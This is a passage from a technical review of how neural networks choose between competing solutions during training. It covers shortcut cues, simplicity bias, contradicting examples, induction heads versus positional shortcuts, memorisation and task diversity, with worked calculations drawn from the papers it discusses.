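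The trained network did not use sparse codewords. Every neuron read every input, with one of two weights assigned apparently at random. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: A has the positive weight for both, C has the negative weight for both, and B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, their activations are:

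| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. A third active input disturbs individual neurons, but the readout averages over hundreds of them. Other combinations of the same four groups would give the other logical functions of the two inputs, so the hidden layer is not specialised for AND.

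Hänni and colleagues had proved that the task is possible with a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3), using a construction that connects each neuron to only a few inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their codewords resemble this construction, though their network computes ReLUs rather than ANDs. Newgas's network learned a dense circuit for the original task instead, and an approximate analysis of its noise suggests that the dense circuit gives a lower loss when very few inputs are active. The circuit stayed dense even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair of inputs, so evidently we can't reliably predict which circuit training will find from a proof that one works.

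With ten or more active inputs, particularly when the network had no more neurons than inputs, training tended to produce degenerate solutions. In one, the output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the number of its inputs that were active. This is a linear function, so the network was not computing the AND.

### Controls for the original experiment

The simplest control would have been to make the embedding directions exactly perpendicular, which is easy with 1,000 dimensions and 100 features. This makes M zero, and the loss returns to the naive level.

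Varying the width of the embedding would also have raised doubts. By the rough formula above, the loss should rise from 0.064 at a width of 1,000 to 0.072 at 10,000, and approach 0.0833 at still larger widths. If the mixing were only a nuisance, the loss should keep falling as the width grows, because random directions overlap less in a wider space. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 because the trained network beat the naive baseline at that width, and narrower embeddings caused too much interference. Choosing a setting because it beats the baseline favours settings with a helpful amount of mixing, which may explain why this width gives nearly the best σ. The LessWrong post treats this as a coincidence.

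A baseline fitted to the same labels as the network would also have helped. Testing each network at other firing probabilities would have revealed the two solutions, but not the problem with the labels. Checking that the network treats all features alike would not have been enough either, because the compressed computation model and the fourth-power network both pass this check.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also ran the reverse of the embedding control, putting the random embedding back into their fourth-power network, still without the residual connection, and retraining it. The codewords again had 5 to 7 neurons, 99.9% of the swaps succeeded, and the three-number version again had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. They also trained a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its error was spread almost as evenly across the features, but they did not check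 whether it used the same codes.

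## Easy cues that predict the label

In a classification task, several features may predict the label, and a network can reach a low loss with any of them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which one the network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The paper defines a shortcut cue as one that is more available than the intended feature but less predictive.

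Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples and a harder feature always does, with two equally common labels. A network could use the cue alone, use the cue and memorise the exceptions in its training set, or use the intended feature:

| Strategy | Training set | New examples, same distribution | Cue random | Cue always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Cue plus memorised exceptions | 100% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
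| Intended feature | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing on new examples from the same distribution reveals the memorised exceptions, which training accuracy alone does not. But if the cue were 99% predictive, accuracy would be only one percentage point lower on the new examples than in training. Making the cue random in the new examples widens the gap to 50 points in either case.

Once a network has learned the cue, the intended feature can also lower its loss by less. Guessing gives an average log loss of 0.693. The best use of a cue that matches the label 90% of the time lowers this to 0.325, about half the original loss, and a 99% cue lowers it to 0.056, about 8%.

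### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues generate each example from a label y, equal to 1 or −1, and two numbers, z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the core feature. Each number is the label times a constant μ, plus normally distributed noise of variance 1. The best guess of the label from either number alone is that number's sign, so μ determines the predictivity, meaning how often the sign is correct. The sign is correct 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 85% when μ is 1.04. In the main experiments, the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.6.

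The network receives a 100-dimensional input,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplifications α_s and α_c set the availability. Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, so an optimal classifier makes the same decisions at any amplification. (Passing a feature through random non-linear layers before adding it to the input is another way to make it less available.)

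To measure what a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculate

reliance = (2/n) (|Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_sᵢ)| − |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_cᵢ)|)

Here n is the number of test points and ŷᵢ is the network's decision, coded as 0 or 1. The result is 1 for a network that uses only the cue and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

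The subtraction matters because the optimal classifier also uses the cue. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal weight on z_s is about 0.4 times the weight on z_c. If the cue's predictivity falls below about 0.78, its optimal weight becomes negative, because the cue is then more useful for estimating the noise in the core feature than for predicting the label directly.

When the two features were equally predictive, non-linear networks preferred the more available one. If the cue was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. At a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias toward the cue grew with the depth of the network. Networks with a single linear hidden layer had little bias, but replacing the linear units with ReLU or tanh units created a bias. A similar preference appeared when images showed the two features as a circle and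 a square, with the colour of each shape representing its value. An 18-layer image classifier favoured the circle when it was larger, even when it was less predictive.

A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks in the same paper finds no availability bias in linear networks, while ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of α and μ. A cue with predictivity 0.85 would need only 1.24 times the amplification of a core feature with predictivity 0.9 for their products to be equal. The analysis assumes little noise and approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a polynomial, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. It therefore gives the direction of the bias but provides little information about its size.

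Predictivity and availability can be set independently in the data, but they may depend on each other when measured on a network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures a cue's availability from a network's learning behaviour and finds that measured availability rises with the cue's correlation with the label. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than the others.

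### Cues that predict the label equally well

A network does not necessarily use cues equally when they predict the label equally well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two standard image classifiers on generated images of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. In some datasets, two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. After training the classifiers, Hermann and Lampinen trained a linear decoder to read each feature from the network's activations.

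Colour was easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, so how easily a feature could be decoded before training indicated whether training would favour it. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to decode, even though that feature also predicted the label perfectly.

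A network does not always use everything that a decoder shows it represents. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) directly tested which cues networks use. Their training images varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation, each with three possible values. All four cues always agreed, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. At test time the cues varied independently, and the researchers scored the network's answers against each cue in turn. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the correct answer and 33.3% when any other cue does.

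Two of the three architectures came close to these scores. The third, a residual network, also relied most on colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same across ten random starts.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Earlier theoretical work had found that far more weight settings implement simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple function. Scimeca and colleagues' estimates of each cue's complexity correlate with the observed preferences. But description length can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-feature experiment the signs of z_s and z_c are equally simple rules, and amplifying one feature changes which one the network uses.

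### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. It can make a network rely more on a simple feature than on a harder one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small five-layer network on strings of 32 bits. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a linear function could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that required computing a parity. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

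*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. Its synthetic inputs have 50 coordinates, each of which perfectly predicts the label by itself. A single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes. Along each of the others, the classes occupy alternating slabs, and with five slabs a boundary needs four pieces.

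To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates across the test examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the others at once had no effect, even in a version with 249 complex coordinates. The networks were capable of learning the slabs, because they learned them perfectly from the same number of examples when the simple coordinate was absent. For a simplified version with one three-slab coordinate, Shah and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer produces this result.

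They then made the simple coordinate uninformative in 10% of examples, which left it 95% predictive, while each seven-slab coordinate remained perfectly predictive. The networks still relied only on the simple coordinate and scored 94% to 95% on new examples, despite an extensive search over training settings. Their training accuracy was 98% to 99.9%, higher than the simple coordinate allows, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative examples. Averaging several networks or training on deliberately perturbed inputs did not make them use the slabs either.

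### How the amount of data changes the choice

A recent explanation treats simplicity bias as a trade-off that depends on the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare each solution to a way of compressing the labels. Its total cost in bits is the length of a description of the solution plus the cost of encoding the labels with its predictions. The description is a fixed cost, while the label cost grows with the number of examples. The best solution therefore switches from the cue to the intended feature at

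N* = (extra bits to describe the intended feature) / (bits it saves per example)

With a cue that predicts the label 90% of the time, each label still takes 0.469 bits to encode, while with a perfect feature it takes none. If the feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue, using it makes the total description shorter after about 2,100 examples. With a 99% cue, each label takes only 0.081 bits, so the switch comes at about 12,400 examples.

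Marty and colleagues estimate description length from how quickly a network learns. They train it on more and more examples and add up the extra loss on new examples before its performance levels off. This measure depends on the network and the training procedure, so, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it could also reflect amplification.

They tested the prediction on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and colour was an easier but less reliable cue. Networks trained on few examples used colour, and those trained on more used digit shape. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to shape after fewer examples. Across all the configurations they tried, including those with a different competing cue, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks shifted gradually and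 used both features near the switching point.

This account suggests why the earlier preferences were so strong. Hermann and Lampinen's network had 256 training examples. Replacing an 80% feature with a 90% one saves 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits in total, which may be less than the extra bits needed to learn a parity. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the simple coordinate leaves a tenth of the labels a coin toss, so learning the slabs as well can save only 0.1 bits per label. If the network needs N examples to learn the slabs without the simple coordinate, learning them takes at most about N bits. With the simple coordinate present, the network could therefore need up to ten times as many examples before learning the slabs saves more bits than it takes.

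More data can also make a network less robust. In another set of experiments, Marty and colleagues added watermarks to the digits, using a different collection of patterns for each of several data sources. Watermarks and digit shape together predicted the training labels better than shape alone, but to use the watermarks, the network had to learn many arbitrary patterns. It relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, and less once there were enough examples to learn the watermarks.

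### Examples that contradict the cue

Instead of collecting more of the same data, a designer can break the correlation between the cue and the label in some of the examples. A linear model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows what this changes. The input has two numbers:

x = (β_c y, β_s a)

The core feature y is the label itself, and a is a cue that equals the label with probability α. Their strengths are β_c and β_s. The cue dominates learning when

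β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

If both weights begin at zero, this condition compares how fast they grow at the start of training. At α = 0.9, the cue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to meet it.

The outcome after long training is different. If the cue always agrees with the label, the data contain only two distinct points, and gradient descent on a logistic loss approaches weights proportional to β_c and β_s. When the features later disagree, the stronger one determines the answer. If even a small share of examples contradict the cue, all four combinations occur, and the boundary with the largest margin ignores the cue. Training approaches that boundary however rare the contradictions are, but it can take a very long time. The starting condition and the long-run outcome are probably both relevant to the small bias of Hermann and colleagues' linear networks, since strength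 affects a linear network's early learning more than its final solution.

Non-linear networks have no such general guarantee. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs are equal, which is the XOR function. The third input is a cue that contradicts the label in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. Each training batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions.

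The cue correlates directly with the label, so its weights grow quickly from the start. Neither XOR input correlates with the label by itself, so the network gains nothing until it uses both, and the XOR weights grow much more slowly at first. As the network's predictions from the cue become more confident, its errors on ordinary examples shrink, and so does the gradient for learning XOR.

Contradicting examples limit this confidence. With λ = 0.1, a tenth of the examples contradict the cue, and a network that uses only the cue does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of 90%. Its error is then 0.1 on each ordinary example and 0.9 on each contradicting one. Multiplied by their frequencies, both groups contribute 0.09 to the gradient towards XOR, so the contradicting examples supply half of it. They also keep the other half from vanishing, because without them the network's confidence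 would keep rising and its errors on ordinary examples would approach zero.

In a simplified model of a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR weight then grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, their formula implies that it takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the cue at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 0.1, and about 31 times as long at λ = 0.001. (The formula does not apply near λ = 0.5, where the cue is useless and the rate comes out as zero.)

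If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, the full network provably ends up almost always right on ordinary examples and almost always wrong on contradicting ones, even with about as much training as XOR would need without the cue. In a simulation with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the XOR weights stayed small throughout the run shown. With larger values of λ, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Other neurons still represented the cue, however, so correct answers on contradicting examples do not show that a network has stopped computing the shortcut.

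### How large the share has to be

No single share of training examples with an independently set cue is always enough to stop a network from relying on that cue. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, varied this share in three kinds of task. The network had to predict one binary variable, and a second variable, normally correlated with the first, served as a possible cue. In a chosen share of the training examples, they set the second variable independently of the first. A random, balanced two-valued cue still agrees with the label half of the time, so setting it independently in 1% of the examples produces contradictions in only about 0.5% of the training set.

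- When a straight line could separate the classes, about 1% of decorrelated examples was enough. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by little more than 1% when the correlation disappeared, and with separate batches for the decorrelated examples it did not fall at all.
- When the intended boundary was much more complicated than the cue's, accuracy fell by about 30% in the worst settings, even with separate batches. More decorrelated examples reduced the loss of accuracy, and so did larger networks.
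- When the classes overlapped, so that the intended feature could not predict every label, accuracy fell by roughly 1.5% to 3%. Here larger networks relied more on the cue, especially when decorrelated examples were scarce.

The opposite effects of network size could arise because a larger network can learn a complicated boundary more easily, but can also use the cue to fit training labels that the intended feature can't explain. Sreekumar and Boddeti did not inspect the weights to test this explanation. They varied boundary complexity and class overlap in different datasets, so their results do not give one threshold that covers both.

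In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the simple coordinate was uninformative in 10% of examples, ten times the share that was enough for a straight boundary, yet the networks still did not use the slabs. A network that trains repeatedly on a fixed set can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the feature that explains them. The uninformative values also lay in a narrow band around zero, so the network could handle these examples separately without making less confident predictions from the cue elsewhere.

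When one cue is decorrelated from the label, the network may also come to rely on another. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the predictive cues, the networks mainly used scale. A designer who wants a network to learn shape has to break the label's correlation with both colour and scale, then test each remaining cue separately.

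## Varied and repeated training sequences

Examples that contradict a cue make it less reliable. A designer can also discourage a shortcut without such examples, by varying the data so that the shortcut requires many separate rules while one intended rule still covers every example. Kawata, Song and colleagues work out how much variety this takes in a small copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025).

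### Copying the token after a trigger

Each sequence consists of filler tokens, a trigger, an output token, more filler and the same trigger again. The network then has to predict the same output token. The trigger comes from a set of N_trg triggers, and the other tokens come at random from the rest of the vocabulary.

In the training data, the two stretches of filler always have the same length ℓ, called the gap, so the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2. With a gap of 3, these are positions 9 and 5. A network can therefore learn to copy the token at position 5 whenever it is at position 9, regardless of what the tokens are. It can also form an induction head, which works at any position. Both mechanisms are right on every training sequence, but they give different answers when the gaps are unequal. With gaps of 1 and 5, the second trigger is still at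 position 9, but the answer is at position 3.

Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the gaps by a max-sum ratio. If a gap of ℓ has probability q_ℓ, the ratio is

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

A single gap gives R = 1, whatever its length. If the gaps 1 to 4 are equally likely, the probabilities cancel and R = 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.48. If the gaps are 10 to 13 instead, R is only about 0.28, because the values of 1/ℓ are nearly equal. With four gaps, R can't be lower than 1/4.

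Two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N_trg, provably separate the mechanisms. When R is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits into its context. When R is above the upper threshold, the network fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. The theorem does not settle what happens between the two thresholds.

### What one gradient step builds

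The theorem concerns a network with one attention layer. A single layer cannot normally form an induction head, so Kawata and colleagues include the identity of the previous token in each token's vector, along with the token's own identity and position. All weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value weights, which determine what the layer outputs, and one on the key-query weights, which determine where it attends.

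When the weights are zero, attention is uniform, so each of the 2ℓ + 3 positions receives attention of 1/(2ℓ + 3). The gradient from a sequence is proportional to this value, so sequences with long gaps count for less. If we ignore some cross terms, each sequence adds two associations to the key-query weights. The first links position 2ℓ + 3 to position ℓ + 2 and begins the positional shortcut. The second links a trigger to any token that comes right after that trigger, which is the association an induction head needs.

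The positional association is different for every gap, so each one only reaches a strength of q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3). The association for the trigger is the same at every gap, so its contributions add up. However, they are divided among the triggers, since each trigger appears in only 1/N_trg of the sequences. The induction head is therefore stronger than every positional association if

max_ℓ q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3) < (1/N_trg) Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3)

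Dividing by the sum gives the max-sum ratio on the left and 1/N_trg on the right, except that R is defined with ℓ in place of 2ℓ + 3. This substitution makes little difference for long gaps, but for the gaps 1 to 4, R is 0.48, and using 2ℓ + 3 would give 0.37.

### The price of short gaps

Widening the range of gaps lowers R, but very slowly if the range starts at 1, because the shortest gap has so much weight. The table uses 1/N_trg itself as the threshold and shows the narrowest range of equally likely gaps that brings R down to it.

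| Triggers | Range starting at 1 | Range starting at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 10 to 12 |
| 5 | 1 to 83 | 10 to 16 |
| 10 | 1 to 12,367 | 10 to 26 |

Starting with longer gaps is far more effective than adding more of them. But longer sequences take more computation, which for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore look for the distribution with the smallest average of ℓ² that still reaches the threshold. The best choice uses the gaps from 1 to N_trg, with probabilities proportional to their length. For five triggers these are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, which makes all the q_ℓ/ℓ equal. The average of ℓ² is then 15, compared with 173 for equally likely gaps from 10 to 16 and 2,338 for gaps from 1 to 83. (This counts only the computation per sequence. The optimum could change if some distributions need more training examples than others.)

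### Trained networks and the limits of the theorem

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer network on many ranges of gaps between 3 and 15, with 8,192 examples each. In the test, they kept sequences at lengths used in training but moved the first trigger. Accuracy tended to rise as the range widened, and sequences with more triggers needed a wider range to reach the same accuracy.

The network made the predicted kinds of mistakes. It often copied the token at the midpoint, where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal. It also copied from the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, which leave the strongest positional association. Both mistakes became rarer as the ranges widened. A three-layer transformer, with all its weights trained together by a standard optimiser, followed the same trend with a more gradual transition.

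That last experiment used a single trigger. If the threshold were exactly 1/N_trg, it would be 1 here, and no distribution of gaps can exceed 1. A narrow range therefore shouldn't have caused positional mistakes, but the three-layer network made them anyway. The theorem predicts how the threshold changes with the number of triggers, but it doesn't reliably predict the threshold's value, especially in a deeper network.

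The proof differs from ordinary training in other ways. The input already includes the previous token, so the network does not have to learn the first of an induction head's two layers. The proof also covers only one step on each set of weights. Later training might not remove the shortcut, since the shortcut is right on all the training data, but the proof does not cover this. For finite training sets, its guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size. The proof assumes that the network encodes each token's absolute position. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts arise when a network encodes only the distance between tokens, as many do.

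### Counting instead of following the steps

Earlier work had found transformers whose solutions failed outside the range of their training data. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to track the state of simple machines that update their state with each input symbol. The simplest machine stores one bit and flips it at every 1, so its state is the parity of the 1s so far. Following the machine step by step through 100 symbols takes 100 updates, but the transformers had at most 16 layers.

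Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They prove that an entirely correct shortcut exists for every machine with finitely many states. In their experiments, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences for each of the 19 machines.

In principle, one layer can compute parity if attention adds up the ones and the rest of the layer turns the count into odd or even. But an ordinary network has no built-in way to tell odd from even, so it has to learn the answer for the counts in its training data. Fresh random sequences of 100 bits are almost never identical, but about 99.8% of them have between 35 and 65 ones, so the network gets hardly any examples with very few or very many ones.

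Accuracy fell as Liu and colleagues moved the share of ones away from one half, and it was lowest for counts that had been rare in training. They inferred the counting mechanism from this pattern rather than from the weights. A recurrent network, which updates a state at each symbol, stayed at 100% accuracy, as did a transformer that wrote out the intermediate states and attended mainly to recent positions.

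*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar shortcut in a reasoning task it introduced, LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations). The input is a shuffled list of assignments such as a = +1, b = −a and c = +b, and the network has to give the value of every variable. With twelve variables, transformers trained from scratch learned the last variable in the chain before almost all the others, even though the obvious method, working along the chain, reaches it last.

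The last variable is easy to find because its name appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the total number of minus signs is odd. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks counted the signs, though they did not trace the computation. Counting all the signs does not help with the variables in the middle. Networks trained on labels for the first five variables and the last one did much worse on their six unlabelled variables than networks trained on labels for the first six did on theirs. Both groups had six labelled variables, but in the first group one of the six could be found more easily, by counting signs.

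In LEGO's ordinary setting, starting from a transformer pretrained on text greatly improved performance on longer chains. Much of the benefit came from two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and one linking neighbouring tokens. Zhang and colleagues got a similar improvement by first training a new network on random data to produce these patterns.

### Storing examples instead of features

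A network may not need a rule if its training set is small enough, because it can store the examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied this in the ReLU output model in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). They used two hidden dimensions and 10,000 equally important features, each with a firing probability of 0.001. They rescaled each input to length 1 and trained repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples.

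An example in this data has about ten active features, and two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time. A small training set of T examples therefore acts like T separate items that never occur together, which is ideal for superposition. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the columns of W for the features were scattered without a clear pattern.

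If no two examples share a feature, such a polygon can store any number of them. To reproduce one example, the network has to turn on its features and use negative biases to keep the features of the neighbouring corners off. This works if the squared length of the hidden vectors is at least

1/(1 − cos(360°/T))

which is about 5 for 10 examples, 46 for 30 and 507 for 100. In the trained networks, the vectors grew until T was about 30 and then shrank, so the larger polygons probably stored their examples only roughly. Weight decay would have this effect.

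With about 5,000 or more training examples, the networks represented features. Five features formed a pentagon, and the networks ignored nearly all the rest. Between the small-data regime and this one, neither the features nor the examples were cleanly arranged, and the test loss was higher than with less data. This rise and fall of the test loss is called double descent.

Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn each replicated the main pattern in comments published with the paper. Jermyn's networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn features instead of 5,000, and he could not find the reason for the difference. He found that the number needed depended on the firing probability but not on the weight decay. With two hidden dimensions, the networks began learning features when each feature had appeared about ten times. At a firing probability of 0.001, that means about 10,000 examples, which is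 between 5,000 and 20,000. The rule was less exact with more hidden dimensions.

Jermyn then put copies of one example into a training set that was otherwise large enough for the network to learn features. Two or three copies made no difference, but in a set of 30,000 examples, five copies were enough for the network to store that example in place of one of the five features. In a set of T examples, learning a feature helps on the Tp examples that contain it, where p is the firing probability. Each example has about np active features, where n is the number of features, so storing an example that appears R times helps on about R × np feature values. By this rough calculation, storing the example should help more than learning a feature when R exceeds T/n, which is 3 here. In larger training sets, the measured boundary was close to 0.4 T/n.

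### How many tasks the data contain

A dataset can have fresh examples at every step and still lack variety if the examples all come from a few underlying tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with linear regression. Each training sequence contains up to 16 pairs, each with an input x of eight numbers and a target y = w·x plus noise. The network has to predict each target from the pairs before it. The vector w defines the task and stays the same within a sequence. The training data use only M different vectors.

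Two methods give good predictions. The first stores the M vectors and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum covers the pairs so far. Vectors that fit the pairs badly get almost no weight. The second method is ridge regression, which ignores the list and estimates w from the pairs alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

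Here the rows of X are the inputs so far and y is the list of their targets. Ridge regression is the best method for new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, but the stored list is best for the M training tasks themselves. A network that generalises therefore has a higher training loss than one that uses the stored list, whereas in the copying task both mechanisms were equally good in training.

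With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the stored list. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. The stored list also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but the transformers did so with far fewer tasks. Raventós and colleagues located the change by training on more sequences from the same tasks. This moved the network's predictions towards the stored list when there were up to 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) tasks, and towards ridge regression when there were 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) or more. Even at 2¹⁵ tasks, the shortest runs contained about 3,900 sequences per task, so the network's generalisation was not due to seeing too few examples of each task.

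The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of input dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. It was lower for a smaller network, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². More weight decay also lowered it but made the predictions worse.

Under the compression account of simplicity bias, a network trained on enough data should eventually use the stored list, because the list gives a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above the threshold, even when they trained the small network four times as long. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in a related task, which may explain part of the disagreement. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can either use an induction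 head to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence or identify which of the K stored chains generated it.

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them without ever forming the induction head. Networks trained on more chains formed it, but later replaced it with memorisation if there were fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this upper limit from how the delay before memorisation lengthened as the number of chains grew. They attribute the limit to how many chains the memorising circuit can store.

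The first threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. Near 94 chains, networks trained with different random seeds reached different solutions. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, even though it did not change what the network could represent. Speeding up memorisation by including each chain's identity in the input raised the threshold tenfold.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of documents made from a limited number of topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first and the specialised one later replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. A network that generalises when training stops might therefore still have specialised with more training, so judging the effect of variety requires checkpoints from different stages of training.

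### When repetition speeds learning

All these results favour variety, but repetition can help too. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains one way it does. In the paper's simplest task, a sequence contains L random tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last token. The network has to learn the function and learn to attend to the last token.

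At the start of training, attention gives each of the L tokens a weight of 1/L, so the network gets only a faint signal for learning the function. Attention gets no signal until the network has learned part of the function. After that, each makes the other easier to learn. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time, roughly proportional to L√d, and then drops suddenly.

If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, it starts with B times the attention, and the flat stretch becomes B times shorter. Repetition across sequences works less directly. Suppose the relevant token is the same special token in a share r of the sequences. The flat stretch is then proportional to

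L√d / √(r²d + (1 − r)²)

With d = 64, this makes it 17% shorter at r = 0.1 and a quarter as long at r = 0.5. The network quickly learns what the function does to the special token, which is enough to draw attention to the right position and make the other directions easier to learn. In the long run, however, the network learns those directions more slowly than it would from varied data.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers to look up a value in a list of key-value pairs, which requires an induction head. Repetition within the sequence sped up learning by a factor of up to four, and repetition across sequences by a factor of up to two, measured on test data without repetition. But too much repetition introduced a shortcut that fails on lists without repeats. When the queried key occurs several times in the list, its value is often the most frequent one, so the network can answer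 by choosing the most frequent value.

Repeating a small dataset can also speed up training for reasons unrelated to attention. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute the parity of 6 hidden bits out of 20. Training repeatedly on a random set of 2¹⁴ inputs took about 1,500 steps, compared with more than 2,000 for training on all 2²⁰. Each step on the small set processed 1/64 as many inputs.

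They trace the speed-up to chance correlations in the small set, which are of order 1/√N for N examples. These make the second layer's weights grow quickly, which gives the first layer a stronger gradient. The correlations need not relate to the task. Training first on random labels sped up learning almost as much as training first on the real ones. Choosing better initial weight sizes or separate learning rates for the layers closed most of the gap, and sometimes all of it, so repetition partly makes up for poor default settings. They do not expect the effect in most natural text.

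Chance correlations can also help more directly, as So, Lee and No found in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026). One of their tasks is a cellular automaton called Rule 90, in which each cell's next value is the XOR of its two neighbours. Neither input of an XOR predicts the result by itself, but in a small sample one of them usually correlates slightly with the result, which gives the network an initial signal to learn from. When such biases were deliberately added to the training data, the network generalised sooner on unbiased test data. In the parity experiments, removing comparable biases did not remove the speed-up, so the two mechanisms seem to be separate.

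Whether networks learn faster from a smaller dataset depends on the task. Networks trained to fill in a table of alignment scores for two short DNA strings learned fastest with an intermediate number of examples. With three-digit multiplication, more examples made learning faster up to a point and then made little difference.

### What to vary and what to repeat

In the copying task, both variety and repetition can help the induction head. More gap lengths favour it by splitting up the shortcut it should replace. More triggers work against it, because each trigger then appears in fewer sequences and the induction head is strengthened by repeated triggers. Advice to use "diverse data" is therefore too vague, since designers need to vary whatever the shortcut depends on, such as the positions in the copying task, the number of ones in the parity task or the list of vectors in the regression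 task. Repeating other features of the data may be harmless or even helpful.

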